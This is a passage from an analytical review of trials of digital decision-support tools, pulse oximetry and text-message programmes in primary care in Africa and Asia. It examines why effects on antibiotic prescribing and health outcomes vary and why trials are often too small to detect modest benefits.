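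That interval is too wide to rule out a useful benefit, but it does exclude a fall of 34 points, the cautious estimate for ePOCT+ in Tanzania. It is wide because prescribing differed so much between clinics. Staff prescribed antibiotics to no patients at one centre and to 96% at another. The intra-cluster correlation is the share of the variation that lies between clinics rather than between patients of the same clinic. Wynberg and colleagues had planned for 0.025, but it was 0.43. At that level, 4,752 patients in 30 clinics provide about as much information as 70 unrelated patients would.

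The results from Kenya and Senegal lie between those from Tanzania and Cambodia. Langet, Faye and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of introducing pulse oximetry and clinical decision support algorithms*, compared care in 39 clinics before and after they received pulse oximeters and tablets with decision support, but no CRP test. The study was part of the four-country TIMCI project (Tools for Integrated Management of Childhood Illness). Among children aged two months to five years, antibiotic prescribing fell from 84% to 56% in Kenya and from 64% to 43% in Senegal. After adjustment, the falls were 28 points in Kenya and 14 in Senegal. The researchers checked the prescription or medicines the parent was carrying, or the clinic's records, so they could count a child whether or not staff had opened the tool.

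The study's weakness is its lack of a comparison group. The earlier period overlapped with the COVID-19 pandemic, and in Senegal health workers were on strike from two weeks after the tool arrived until the study ended. Parents also described sicker children in the earlier period, reporting at least one danger sign in 12% of them, compared with 7% later. The researchers adjusted for this, but illness that parents did not mention could still explain some of the fall.

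In routine programmes, decision-support tools have mostly changed how health workers examine patients more than how they treat them. The IeDA trial in Burkina Faso followed this pattern. Examination improved most for danger signs. Sarrassat and colleagues found that staff carried out 95% of these checks in the districts with tablets and 34% in the others.

The health agency of Adamawa State, Nigeria, introduced ALMANACH in 2017, as the area was recovering from the Boko Haram insurgency. ALMANACH is a modified electronic version of IMCI, and ePOCT+ descends from it. *Results from one-year use of an electronic Clinical Decision Support System* (Bernasconi, Crabbé and colleagues, 2019) compares 235 consultations observed in six health centres after a year with a survey from before the launch. Staff in Nigeria, and in a similar programme in Afghanistan, checked more of the IMCI signs once they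 had the tool.

Reviewers disagree about whether antibiotic prescribing fell in these two countries, and by how much. Tillekeratne, De Soyza and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Clinical Decision Support Tools*, report that it fell in both. Tan and colleagues describe the reductions in routine programmes as smaller than those they found themselves, or absent, and Kulinkina and colleagues cite a later Nigerian study that found no significant fall. The studies were observational, so they show only that the tools may have reduced antibiotic use. Nobody has shown a fall as large as the ePOCT+ trial's in a programme of this kind.

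### Why the results differ

The table sets the main studies side by side. For ePOCT+ it gives the cautious figures, which count every unrecorded treatment as an antibiotic.

| Tool and country | Design | CRP test | Support after training | Consultations with the tool | Antibiotics, without and with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ePOCT+, Tanzania | Randomised | Yes | Visits, messages, comparison between clinics | 76% | 73%, 42% |
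| ePOCT+, Rwanda | Not randomised | Yes | Mentoring, comparison between clinics | 70% | 80%, 43% |
| TIMCI, Kenya | Before and after | No | Mentoring | 77% | 84%, 56% |
| TIMCI, Senegal | Before and after | No | Mentoring | 40% | 64%, 43% |
| EDAM, Cambodia | Randomised | Yes | Occasional refresher sessions | All enrolled patients | 61%, 56% |
| IeDA, Burkina Faso | Randomised | No | Monthly supervision, team coaching | 97% | Correct prescriptions: 78%, 77% |

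Tan and colleagues put the content of their software first among the reasons for its success, especially the CRP test. The evidence for this comes from an earlier version, e-POCT. Under the IMCI charts, a two-year-old with a cough and fast breathing has pneumonia and gets amoxicillin. Under e-POCT, if she has no sign of severe illness, the nurse tests her blood, and she gets an antibiotic for her chest only if her CRP is at least 80 milligrams per litre. Otherwise the software classes the infection as viral.

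*A novel electronic algorithm using host biomarker point-of-care tests* (Keitel, Kagoro and colleagues, 2017) compared e-POCT with ALMANACH among 3,192 feverish children in Dar es Salaam. Children were randomised individually, and clinicians employed for the study used both tools. The clinicians prescribed antibiotics to 11.5% of children with e-POCT and 29.7% with ALMANACH, and fewer children in the e-POCT group failed to recover (2.3% against 4.1%). With ALMANACH, 70% of the antibiotics went to children with non-severe respiratory infections, the group for which the CRP rule makes a difference.

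The study also followed 544 children in routine care, and 94.9% of them got antibiotics. Most of the difference between that rate and 11.5% is between routine staff and study clinicians using ALMANACH, which has no CRP test. The routine group was not randomised, and study clinicians were more likely than ordinary staff to follow the software's advice.

Giving staff a CRP test without much else does little to reduce antibiotic use. *The impact of interventions to modify antibiotic use in children* (Hardman, Chareka and colleagues, 2026) reports modest reductions in Vietnam and Uganda. In a trial in Thailand and Myanmar, staff with the test prescribed antibiotics to slightly fewer children, but the differences were small enough to be chance. Larger packages have not worked consistently across countries either. One that combined several rapid tests, including CRP, with a diagnostic algorithm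 and training cut antibiotic use from 57.5% to 40.6% in Burkina Faso, according to Tillekeratne and colleagues. In Ghana the reduction was about a tenth, and in Uganda there was none. EDAM included the CRP test but did not clearly reduce prescribing, while prescribing in Kenya fell by 28 percentage points without it. The test probably helps when staff act on the result, but it cannot be the main reason some projects worked and others did not.

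Uptake may explain much of the difference between Kenya and Senegal. Staff used the tool in 77% of consultations in Kenya and 40% in Senegal, and the fall in Kenya was twice as large. Dividing each fall by uptake gives similar figures for each consultation with the tool, 37 points in Kenya and 34 in Senegal. This calculation assumes that the tool caused the whole fall, which the study design does not justify.

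The pattern does not hold elsewhere. In Burkina Faso, staff used the tablet almost every time but did not prescribe any better, and in Cambodia the software produced advice for every patient in the tool group. Uptake limits how much good a tool can do, but it is a poor predictor of the actual benefit.

**Mentoring.** Beynon, Mhalu and colleagues (2025) ran the TIMCI project's randomised trial in Tanzania with almost the same software as ePOCT+, but antibiotic prescribing did not clearly fall. Langet and colleagues suggest three possible reasons. The researchers measured prescribing differently, they worked in different districts, and the ePOCT+ project gave more training and mentoring, with more emphasis on antibiotics. Measurement probably explains little, because observers in the ePOCT+ clinics saw as large an effect as the records showed. Mentoring is the best remaining explanation. It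 also fits Cambodia, where Wynberg and colleagues chose not to monitor or mentor staff, partly so that a health service could copy the programme, and encouraged staff to overrule the software when they disagreed with it.

Support alone is not enough. The Burkina Faso programme had monthly supervision visits and regular team meetings, yet correct prescribing did not rise. The focus of the support may matter more. In Tanzania, supporters concentrated on antibiotics and tablet use, and Tan and colleagues suggest that this is why most of the IMCI checks lagged behind. The Burkina Faso project set out to make staff follow the IMCI charts, and it did improve the checks. So staff may improve mainly on what their supporters monitor. This is still a guess, because every project delivered the software and the support together. A direct test would give all clinics the same tablet and randomise the feedback.

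When researchers first tested ALMANACH in Tanzania, it cut antibiotic prescribing to 15.4% of children, against 84.3% in ordinary care. *New Algorithm for Managing Childhood Illness Using Mobile Technology (ALMANACH)* predicted similar results across most of sub-Saharan Africa and beyond, on the grounds that small children have much the same illnesses from one region to another. That may well be right, but health workers' habits vary much more than the illnesses do. Differences between clinics accounted for about 30% of the variation in prescribing in the ePOCT+ trial in Tanzania, and 43% in Cambodia. Wynberg and colleagues concluded that the norms inside each health centre mattered more than province-wide guidelines. They also report that people there can buy antibiotics freely and widely believe that they help with mild illness, so a nurse who withholds them is going against her patients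 as well as her own routine.

The developers of ePOCT+ hoped to earn trust by involving health workers early. They surveyed 30 Tanzanian health workers about the content and revised the tool after piloting it. In Cambodia, specialist doctors and provincial officials helped to design EDAM, but the staff who would use it did not comment on its content until the training workshop. Wynberg and colleagues regard this as a missed opportunity, although staff opinions of the app were overwhelmingly positive.

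The health workers had reason to doubt some of the software's advice. It recommended hospital for 376 of the 2,324 patients in the tool group, about one in six, but they referred only 25 of these. They said some of the danger signs flagged too many patients, and the researchers saw no sign that ignoring the advice did harm. People who have seen a tool raise false alarms may pay less attention to its other recommendations, though nobody tested this in Cambodia.

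Staff also follow advice to treat more often than advice not to treat. In Cambodia, they prescribed an antibiotic in 76% of the cases where the software recommended one, but withheld antibiotics in only 54% of the cases where it did not. When CRP was above 80, 97% of patients got antibiotics; when it was below 10, which makes a serious bacterial infection unlikely, 38% still did. In Rwanda, staff rarely rejected an antibiotic that the software proposed, but about a quarter of the antibiotics they prescribed were ones it had not proposed. This is understandable, because a nurse will probably never hear about an unnecessary antibiotic but may see a child come back much sicker after withholding a necessary one.

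This makes overprescribing hard to reduce with a tool that only gives advice, and a more accurate algorithm would not necessarily help. EDAM recommended antibiotics for 35% of patients. If staff had always followed that advice, their prescribing rate would have been 25 percentage points lower than in the usual-care clinics, nearly as large a reduction as the one in Tanzania. But more than half of the antibiotics they gave went to patients for whom the software had not recommended them.

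## Why do better decisions seldom show up as better health?

When a nurse rightly withholds an antibiotic, the decision itself brings the benefit, but recognising severe pneumonia helps only if somebody then treats the child, often at a hospital the family still has to reach. The TIMCI project's randomised trial in India and Tanzania (Beynon and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of whether better assessment in the clinic reduces deaths and emergencies.

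### The TIMCI trial

The researchers enrolled 157,677 sick children under five at 172 government clinics between March 2022 and April 2023. In the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh, they randomised 106 clinics to pulse oximeters or usual care. In Tanzania, they randomised 66 clinics to three groups: usual care (21 clinics), oximeters alone (21), and oximeters plus a decision-support tool that follows the IMCI guideline (24). India had no group with the tool because a three-month pilot had shown that the software first needed a lot of adaptation. Staff in every group took a refresher course in IMCI.

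The oximeter detects hypoxaemia, a low level of oxygen in the blood. Hypoxaemia is a strong predictor of death in sick children, and the signs on the IMCI charts often miss it. Staff were supposed to send any child with a reading below 90% to hospital urgently.

A week after each clinic visit, research staff phoned the parents, or went to see those they could not reach by phone. They counted a prompt admission if the child had gone into hospital within 24 hours on the clinic's referral. They counted a severe complication if the child had died, or had gone into hospital without a referral or more than 24 hours after the visit. If the devices helped clinic staff to catch dangerous illness on the first day, prompt admissions should have risen and severe complications should have fallen.

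Urgent referrals became more common. Under usual care, staff referred 126 of 54,318 children aged two months to five years, or about one in 430, and the rates in the other groups were two to four times as high. Very few of the extra referrals led to an admission. There were 12 prompt admissions under usual care, 22 among 56,968 children with the oximeter alone, and 32 among 36,805 with the oximeter and the tool, differences small enough to be due to chance. Severe complications did not fall, and were slightly more common with the oximeter. Under usual care they affected only 77 of the older children (0.14%) and 16 of the 3,188 infants under two months (0.5%).

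Recovery is far more common than hospital admission, so a trial of this size could easily have detected an improvement in recovery. Parents reported that 71.5% of the older children under usual care had recovered within a week, and the share was similar in the other groups.

Low use of the tools explains only part of why better decisions seldom improve health. Tanzanian staff used the decision tool in about 75% of consultations but recorded an oxygen reading for fewer than half of the older children who should have had one. In India, staff recorded a reading for 94%, but severe complications did not fall there either.

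### Where the sickest children dropped out

The trial gives an unusually clear view of the care cascade, the steps between a correct decision and a healthier patient. The table shows what happened to the Tanzanian children aged two months to five years whose oxygen reading was below 90%. Each percentage is a share of the children who reached the step above.

| Step | Oximeter alone | Oximeter and decision tool |
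|---|---|---|
| Reading below 90% | 91 | 93 |
| Staff referred the child urgently | 16 (18%) | 46 (49%) |
| Family went to the hospital | 3 (19%) | 9 (20%) |
| Hospital admitted the child | 3 (100%) | 8 (89%) |
| Hospital records show oxygen treatment | 0 | 0 |

Staff who had the tool referred nearly three times as many of these children as staff without it, a difference much too large to be chance. But only about one in five referred families went to the hospital, whether or not the staff had the tool. With the tool, 8 of 93 children were admitted to the hospital, compared with 3 of 91 without it, and with such small numbers that difference could be chance.

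A more persuasive tool would have made little difference. If staff had referred all 93 children and families had still gone to hospital at the same rate, about 18 children would have arrived. If staff had referred the same 46 children but four in five families had gone, about 37 would have arrived. Among infants under two months, staff with the tool referred 8 of the 12 with low oxygen, and according to the parents none of the 8 reached a hospital.

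Clinics could join the trial only if they had oxygen on site or referred patients to a hospital that had it. Yet across both countries, the researchers found a record of oxygen treatment for only one referred child with a low reading, who was in India. Hospitals may have treated others without recording it, although the researchers found records for most of the admitted children.

Some children counted as not referred may have been referred but not taken to hospital, because a nurse may not write down a referral that the mother has already refused. *Prevalence of hypoxemia among sick children, aged under-five years*, a study in Uttar Pradesh, suggests that staff may also decide not to refer a child because they trust their own judgement more than the oximeter. In that study too, staff referred only half of the severely hypoxaemic children who had a cough or difficulty breathing, and about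 a fifth of the hypoxaemic children reached the referral hospital.

Distance and cost kept families from hospital here, as they do elsewhere. *Digital Tools Help Identify Severe Illness, but Hospital Access Remains a Barrier* (2025), a statement from Swiss TPH, which coordinated TIMCI, also lists two other factors: doubts about the quality of hospital care, and who in the family has the power to decide. Solving one of these problems may not be enough. Beynon and colleagues cite a study in Bangladesh in which 81% of parents of children with severe pneumonia refused referral even though the project helped with logistics, and one in Uganda in which staff referred fewer than half of children with low blood oxygen despite free transport.

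The table also leaves out children whose oxygen nobody measured. If low oxygen was as common among them as among the measured children, the clinics that had only the oximeter missed roughly another hundred cases. The true number is probably lower, because staff are more likely to use the oximeter when a child looks ill.

Even if no child had been lost at any step of the cascade, few complications would have been prevented. Of the 184 children in the table, 11 went into hospital after a referral and the researchers recorded a severe complication for 9. Most of the rest survived without oxygen treatment or a hospital stay. Some of them may have had wrong readings and others probably had a brief illness, so hospital treatment could have done little for them.

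### Bringing the oxygen to the clinic

*Solar-powered oxygen, quality improvement and child pneumonia deaths* (Duke, Pulsan and colleagues, 2020) describes a project in Papua New Guinea that spared many children the journey to hospital. The project gave 38 remote health facilities with small wards pulse oximeters and machines that concentrate oxygen from the air, along with solar panels to run them. It also trained staff, and a paediatrician and a technician visited every four to six months to solve problems.

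Deaths fell from 2.83 to 1.17 for every 100 children admitted with pneumonia (rate ratio 0.41, 95% interval 0.24 to 0.71). Referrals to larger hospitals also fell, from 11.3% of admitted children to 4.1%. In Papua New Guinea, fewer referrals meant that more children could get treatment where they already were, whereas in TIMCI more referrals were a sign of success because treatment was elsewhere.

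This was a before-and-after study, so the size of the fall is doubtful. The researchers also chose facilities with committed staff and replaced some that kept poor records. Newborn deaths did not fall, and pneumonia deaths rose in five of the facilities. Still, a fall of more than half is large, and earlier work in the country's provincial hospitals had found that better oxygen supplies cut pneumonia deaths by up to 35%. The equipment, installation and training cost about $59,000 for each facility, far more than a tablet. An earlier model predicted that oximeters would lead to 150,000 fewer child deaths a year, but it used data from hospitals with this kind of support, not from clinics that could only refer patients.

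### Why trials miss modest benefits

A tool that prevents a few deaths among thousands of mildly ill patients may be well worth having, but a trial of ordinary size will probably not detect it. The number of patients needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the share of patients with the bad outcome under usual care, and p₂ is the share expected with the tool. The value 1.96 keeps the risk of declaring a useless tool effective at the customary 5%, and 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the benefit if it is real (80% power).

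*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of deaths and hospital admissions of 0.4% without an AI assistant and 0.3% with one in Kenyan clinics. A fall of that size would prevent one in four of these events.

1. The terms in square brackets are 0.004 × 0.996 + 0.003 × 0.997 = 0.006975.
2. Multiplying by (1.96 + 0.84)², which is 7.84, gives 0.0547.
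3. The squared difference is 0.001² = 0.000001, and dividing by it gives about 55,000.

So a trial would need about 55,000 patients in each group, or 110,000 in all, which agrees with the Kenyan researchers' own estimate of more than 100,000. The formula also comes close to the number Duke and colleagues planned for. They wanted a 90% chance of detecting a fall in pneumonia deaths from 4% to 3%, so 1.28 replaces 0.84 in the formula, which gives about 7,100 children in each period. Adding a standard correction gives the 7,295 they planned for.

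For a cluster-randomised trial, researchers multiply the required number of patients by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of patients in each cluster and ρ is the intra-cluster correlation. Beynon and colleagues planned for 1,680 children at each Tanzanian clinic and a correlation of 0.001. Even this small correlation gives a design effect of 2.68. With the same cluster size and correlation, a trial that needed 55,000 patients in each group would need about 147,000.

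For TIMCI, Beynon and colleagues expected 1.1% of children under usual care to have a severe complication, a figure from an earlier Tanzanian trial, and wanted to detect a fall of 30%. The formula gives about 13,300 children in each group, or 35,700 after the allowance for clusters, close to the 36,960 they planned for in Tanzania. But the actual rate was 0.14% among older children. To detect a 30% fall from that rate, they would have needed about 104,000 children in each group before the allowance and 280,000 after it. TIMCI was one of the largest trials in this field, but it was several times too small to answer its main question.

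The cascade also makes the benefit smaller, and so harder to detect. Suppose that the five extra children, out of 36,805, whom the decision tool brought into hospital each escaped a severe complication as a result. A trial would need more than a million children in each group to detect that benefit, even if it randomised children individually. The tool might also help in ways that don't involve low oxygen, such as a better choice of drug, so its full effect could be larger. But if a trial of a tool used mainly for coughs and colds finds no fewer deaths, a forecaster can conclude very little about whether the tool prevents any.

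### Common outcomes, still no benefit

Rare events are a weak explanation for the results of the CLIP trials on pre-eclampsia. Pre-eclampsia is high blood pressure in pregnancy with signs of damage to the kidneys or other organs, and it can kill both mother and baby. *The Community-Level Interventions for Pre-eclampsia (CLIP) cluster randomised trials* (von Dadelszen, Bhutta and colleagues, 2020) pooled three trials in India, Pakistan and Mozambique, with 69,330 pregnancies in 44 clusters. Community health workers visited women at home with a blood pressure device and an app that estimated their risk. The app could recommend a methyldopa tablet to lower blood pressure, a magnesium sulfate injection to prevent fits, or referral to hospital.

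The mother or baby died or had a serious illness in 24% of pregnancies with the programme and 22% without it. The adjusted odds ratio was 1.17, with an interval from 0.90 to 1.51, which excludes the 20% reduction that the researchers had hoped for. The interval excludes this reduction even though outcomes differed between clusters far more than planned, which made the estimate less precise. The intra-cluster correlation was 0.059, about ten times the expected figure.

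The health workers used the app well. They measured blood pressure at 99.5% of visits, and most women accepted the treatment or referral it advised. But few women could benefit:

- Only 58% of the women in the programme areas had even one visit with the app, and about half of those had visits as often as planned. The researchers had relied on the existing health workers so that governments could copy the programme, and there were too few of them.
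- About 10% of the women checked had high blood pressure, but only about 1% qualified for each drug. Health workers gave methyldopa to 162 women and magnesium sulfate to 133.
- The app's rules looked mainly at systolic pressure, the higher of the two figures in a blood pressure reading. In 62% of the women with high blood pressure, only the lower figure was raised. The researchers had chosen narrow rules partly to avoid overwhelming the hospitals.

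Even if each of those 295 treatments had gone to a different woman and prevented a bad outcome, the rate of bad outcomes across the 36,008 pregnancies in the programme areas would have fallen by only 0.8 percentage points. Referral could have done more, but the project did little to improve the hospitals beyond a few training events.

von Dadelszen and colleagues draw some hope from the women who had eight or more visits. Bad outcomes occurred in 18.6% of them, compared with 27.2% of women in the same areas who had no visits, and after adjustment the odds were 12% lower. This is weak evidence, because nobody randomised the number of visits, and a stillbirth or an early delivery cuts the visits short. Women with one to three visits had more stillbirths than women with none, which is what one would expect if the loss of the baby explains the low number of visits. When the researchers compared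 all women who had at least one visit with women in the control areas, they again found no benefit.

mWellcare, a system for patients with high blood pressure or diabetes in India, failed for different reasons. Prabhakaran, Jha and colleagues (2018), in *Effectiveness of an mHealth-Based Electronic Decision Support System for Integrated Management*, randomised 40 community health centres with 3,698 patients. In the centres with the system, a nurse entered each patient's details on a tablet, which printed a treatment plan for the doctor to accept or change. Patients also got text message reminders.

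After a year, systolic blood pressure had fallen by 13.7 mmHg with the system and 12.7 mmHg without it. The adjusted difference was 0.3 mmHg in favour of the system, with a confidence interval from 3.9 mmHg lower to 3.3 mmHg higher with the system. Average blood sugar over several weeks did not differ either. Patients with the system were much more likely to say they had taken their blood pressure drugs every day of the past week (81% compared with 58%), but their blood pressure was no better. They may have told the interviewers what they thought the interviewers wanted to hear.

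One reason is that the researchers also gave the comparison centres trained nurses and treatment charts, and pressed all 40 centres to keep drugs in stock. They paid for the nurses at 30 of the centres, because the government programme had filled the post at only 10. So the trial measured what the software added to a nurse, training and a better drug supply, and that was very little. It is less clear how much the nurses, training and drug supply achieved, because the researchers had recruited patients with high readings, which tend to fall at the next measurement even without treatment.

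Doctors accepted about 68% of the recommendations. When they refused, it was most often because the centre did not have the drug. Sulfonylureas, a cheap and common class of diabetes drug, were available less than half the time. A more accurate algorithm would have recommended the same missing drugs.

### A programme that reduced deaths

SINEMA is the programme that the 2025 Cochrane review found had halved deaths among stroke patients in rural China. In *Effectiveness of a primary care-based integrated mobile health intervention for stroke management*, Yan, Gong and colleagues (2021) randomised 50 villages in Hebei province, with 1,299 stroke survivors. In half of the villages, the village doctor saw each patient every month, used an app to help check blood pressure and medicines, and earned performance-based payments. These patients also got a daily voice message in the local dialect, because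 many could not read. The programme cost about $24 per patient for the year.

After a year, 4.4% of the patients in the programme had had another stroke, compared with 9.3% of the others, and 20.9% had a disability, compared with 30.2%. The researchers had designed the trial to measure blood pressure because they thought it was too small and short to measure strokes. During the year, 11 patients in the programme and 19 outside it died, and a difference of eight deaths is weak evidence that the programme halves mortality.

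The longer follow-up is more convincing. In *Long-term mortality outcome of a primary care-based mobile health intervention*, Chen, Gong and colleagues (2025) traced every patient for almost six years, although the payments and project support had stopped after the first year. By the end of the follow-up, 121 of 637 patients from the programme villages had died (19.0%), compared with 155 of 662 from the others (23.4%). After adjustment for age, sex and township, the death rate was 27% lower in the programme villages, with an interval from 10% to 41%. Without adjustment, it was about 21% lower. The comparison is fairly sound because the researchers randomised the villages and lost track of nobody, but they studied only one county and don't know exactly why fewer patients died. The difference in systolic blood pressure was still only 2.9 mmHg.

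Trials of remote care for heart failure, in which the heart pumps too weakly, support the same conclusion. *The impact of digital health on hospitalization and mortality* (Nicely, Eichstaedt and colleagues, 2026) pooled 15 randomised trials with 4,568 patients, mostly in Brazil, China and Thailand. Hospital admissions were 27% lower with digital care, and deaths were perhaps 14% lower. Most of the trials were small and at some risk of bias, and in about half of them the digital care was mainly phone calls.

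### What the successes share

The patients in all the successful trials were at high risk of serious harm. Nearly one in ten of the Chinese stroke patients under usual care had another stroke within a year, about 65 times the rate of severe complications among older children in TIMCI. When patients are at high risk, there is more harm to prevent and a benefit is much easier to detect. By the formula, a trial needs only about 410 patients in each group to detect a fall in strokes from 9.3% to 4.4%, before allowing for clusters. The list of successes is therefore biased towards high-risk patients, and tools for mild illness may have benefits that no trial has been large enough to detect.

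In China and Papua New Guinea, the people who used the tools could also complete the treatment themselves. Chinese village doctors can prescribe, and according to *The Implementation of a Primary Care-Based Integrated Mobile Health Intervention*, government policy kept medicines cheap at their clinics. Staff in Papua New Guinea could turn on the oxygen. In TIMCI and CLIP, by contrast, most of the possible benefit depended on hospitals that the projects did not run.

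Repeated contact probably matters too. A village doctor who sees a stroke patient every month has twelve chances a year to notice that she has stopped taking her tablets, while a nurse usually has a single visit to recognise a child's pneumonia.

None of these features guarantees success. mWellcare also treated patients with chronic disease, followed them for a year, and worked through doctors who could prescribe, yet it did no better than its comparison group. This may be because the two trials had different comparison groups. SINEMA's control villages had ordinary care, in which patients mostly had to seek out the doctor themselves, while mWellcare's control centres had a trained nurse who scheduled visits and counselled patients. If so, much of SINEMA's benefit may have come from the monthly visits and the payments rather than from the app. Yan and colleagues had no group that received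 only the visits, so they could not test this. mWellcare comes closest to such a test, but its result is compatible with a benefit from the software of up to about 4 mmHg, which is more than the whole SINEMA programme achieved.

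## Do the effects of small trials survive repetition and national scale?

Researchers have tested most mobile health tools once, in one place, so it is hard to predict whether a good result would hold elsewhere. Phone messages are the main exception. They are cheap and simple enough to test many times, and India and South Africa have each run a messaging service for more than a million people.

### Weekly texts to people with HIV

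HIV drugs keep the virus down only if patients take nearly every dose, for life. In *Effects of a mobile phone short message service on antiretroviral treatment adherence*, Lester, Ritvo and colleagues (2010) tested whether weekly texts would help 538 adults starting treatment at three Kenyan clinics. Half, chosen at random, got usual care. The other half also got WelTel's weekly "Mambo?" texts, and the clinic phoned them if they reported a problem or did not answer in time. At both the six-month and twelve-month visits, 62% of patients who got the texts reported taking more than 95% of their pills, compared with 50% of the others. After a year, blood tests showed a suppressed virus in 57% of patients who got the texts and 48% of those who did not.

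The adherence result is weaker than it looks. Lester and colleagues counted every patient with missing data as a failure, which is reasonable because patients who disappear from a study have often stopped treatment. But among patients who answered the question at both visits, 91% in each group reported good adherence. The whole 12-point gap came from missing answers, which were more common under usual care (45% of patients, compared with 32% in the intervention group).

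The blood tests are better evidence, because the gap remained among the patients who took one (75% compared with 66%). But the main result was barely statistically significant, with a gap of 8.8 points when a trial of this size needed about 8.4. By chance, 19 of the patients who got texts already had too little virus to detect at the start, compared with 10 of the others. After adjustment for such differences, the gap was no longer quite significant. When a trial's result is barely significant, its estimate of the effect is probably too high.

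Lester and colleagues calculated that if 297,800 Kenyans on treatment had received the texts, 26,354 more of them could have had a suppressed virus. This assumes that one more patient has a suppressed virus for every 11 who receive the texts. The confidence interval for that figure ran from about 6 to 227, which would mean anywhere from about 51,000 more people to about 1,300.

By May 2011, researchers and funders were already meeting in Nairobi to prepare to scale up tools with good evidence, according to *A workshop report on HIV mHealth synergy and strategy meeting*. A second Kenyan trial that year, described in *Interventions to improve antiretroviral therapy adherence among adolescents*, compared four kinds of text with no text among 431 patients. None was significantly better than no text. When the researchers pooled the two weekly groups, these did better than the group that got no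 text, but the two daily groups did not. In 2012, *Mobile Phone Text Messaging* described all the rigorous African trials of text reminders for patients on long-term treatment as encouraging.

WHO recommended text messages the same year as a way to keep people with HIV in care. The first WelTel trial, by Lester and colleagues, had not shown this benefit. In that trial, 19% of patients who received texts missed their final visit, compared with 23% of those who did not, a difference that could easily have been chance.

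That December, a trial in Cameroon found no clear benefit. *The Cameroon Mobile Phone SMS (CAMPS) Trial* (Mbuagbaw, Thabane and colleagues, including Lester, 2012) randomised 200 patients at one hospital in Yaoundé, more than twice as many as the four-week Cameroonian trial that Brown used as her example. Patients in the text group received an encouraging message each week with a number to call, but they did not have to reply. At three months the texts seemed to do harm, as 51% of patients who received them rated their adherence above 95%, compared with 67% of those who did not. At six months the figures were 71% and 67%.

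Mbuagbaw and colleagues give several possible reasons for the difference from Kenya. Their patients had already been on treatment for about two years, the messages did not require an answer, the trial was shorter, and the hospital often ran out of drugs in the last two months. The trial was also small. Good adherence was 1.06 times as common with the texts as without them, with a confidence interval from 0.89 to 1.29. That interval includes the Kenyan ratio of 1.24, so the Cameroonian trial did not contradict the Kenyan result, though it failed to confirm it.

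Two later WelTel trials tested the claim that WHO had endorsed. *Effect of an Interactive Text-messaging Service on Patient Retention* (van der Kop, Muhula and colleagues, 2018) reported on 700 people in their first year of HIV care at two clinics in informal settlements in Nairobi. After twelve months, 79% of those who received the texts were still in care, compared with 81% of those who did not. The researchers traced people who missed the appointment and counted them as retained if they were in care elsewhere.

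The last trial followed 600 pregnant women with HIV at six clinics in western Kenya. According to *The effect of an interactive weekly text-messaging intervention on retention*, 70.2% of the women who were sent texts were in care 18 months after giving birth, compared with 68.8% of those who were not. Two other recent Kenyan trials of text messages, with 824 and 1,331 women, also found no effect on staying in care.

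| Trial | People | Main outcome | Without texts | With texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lester and colleagues, Kenya | 538 starting treatment | More than 95% of pills taken | 50% | 62% |
| Same trial | Same people | Virus suppressed at 12 months | 48% | 57% |
| Mbuagbaw and colleagues, Cameroon | 200 already on treatment | Adherence above 95% at 6 months | 67% | 71% |
| van der Kop and colleagues, Kenya | 700 new to care | Still in care at 12 months | 81% | 79% |
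| WelTel for pregnant women, Kenya | 600 | Still in care 18 months after birth | 69% | 70% |

The later trials measured a different outcome, so they don't refute the original finding on the virus. A patient can attend every appointment and still skip pills. But the first trial's gain in adherence came entirely from more patients turning up and answering questions, which is close to what the later trials measured.

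WHO's recommendation has therefore not held up well in Kenya. The researchers in the last trial say their result does not contradict the advice, because texts may still help where clinics offer patients less support. That is possible, but none of these trials shows it. *Economic evaluation of mobile phone text message interventions to improve adherence* (Patel, Kessler and colleagues, 2017) described the failure to use such services at scale as a lost opportunity for global health, but it was published a year before the results from Nairobi.

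### Reminders to health workers

Zurovac and colleagues tested text-message reminders about malaria treatment for health workers in Kenya. According to the systematic review *Community health worker-based mobile health (mHealth) approaches for improving management*, correct use of the recommended malaria drug rose by 23.7 percentage points compared with clinics that received no texts. Six months after the texts stopped, the gain was 24.5 points. Few mobile health trials have found such a large improvement in what health workers do, or checked whether it lasted.

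Steinhardt, Mathanga, Zurovac and colleagues tested text reminders to health workers in Malawi in 2015, in *The Effect of Text Message Reminders to Health Workers*. They randomised 105 health facilities to three groups. Staff in one group got texts about malaria, those in another got texts about malaria, pneumonia and diarrhoea, and the rest got none. As in Kenya, the texts came twice a day for six months. The researchers surveyed 2,360 patients before the texts began and 2,536 afterwards, and found no significant improvement in treatment in either group that got texts.

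Chance may have inflated the Kenyan result, but it probably does not explain all of a 24-point gain that was still there six months later. The two trials' results may also differ because the messages told staff to do different things. *Costs and Cost-Effectiveness of a Mobile Phone Text-Message Reminder Programmes* explains that the Kenyan messages followed the guidelines of the time, which told staff to treat every child with a fever for malaria without waiting for a test. That rule is easy to put in a text and to follow. By 2015, WHO had been advising countries for five years to test before treating, which requires test kits and more time with each patient. No trial has compared the two kinds of message directly, so this explanation is a guess.

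### Messages to millions of mothers

India's Kilkari, the largest service of its kind, phones families once a week from the middle of pregnancy until the child's first birthday. Each call plays a recorded message of a little over a minute from "Dr Anita" on a topic such as contraception, vaccination or feeding. BBC Media Action, the BBC's international charity, designed the service and handed it over to the health ministry in 2019, when it had reached more than 10 million subscribers in 13 states.

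LeFevre, Shah and colleagues (2022), in *The impact of a direct to beneficiary mobile communication program*, evaluated the service while it was running at this scale. They randomly assigned 5,095 pregnant women with access to a phone, in four districts of Madhya Pradesh, to get the calls or not. In the group assigned to get them, 95% of the phone numbers received at least one call, and 65% of subscribers heard at least half of the content of the calls they answered. But 44% of the women in the trial changed their SIM card before it ended, so calls to the old number no longer reached them. One of the country's large phone networks also went bankrupt, and more calls failed.

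The main outcome was whether mothers gave their babies only breast milk for six months. LeFevre and colleagues had hoped the calls would raise the rate by 5 percentage points, but it was 10.8% with the calls and 10.4% without. Based on a national survey, they had also expected a rate of 58% in the comparison group. The actual rate was much lower because their interviewers asked specifically about water, honey, tea and herbal tonics. Many families did not count these as food, so they could agree with the advice to give "only breast milk" and still give them. Interviews also showed that mothers trusted older relatives who recommended the tonics.

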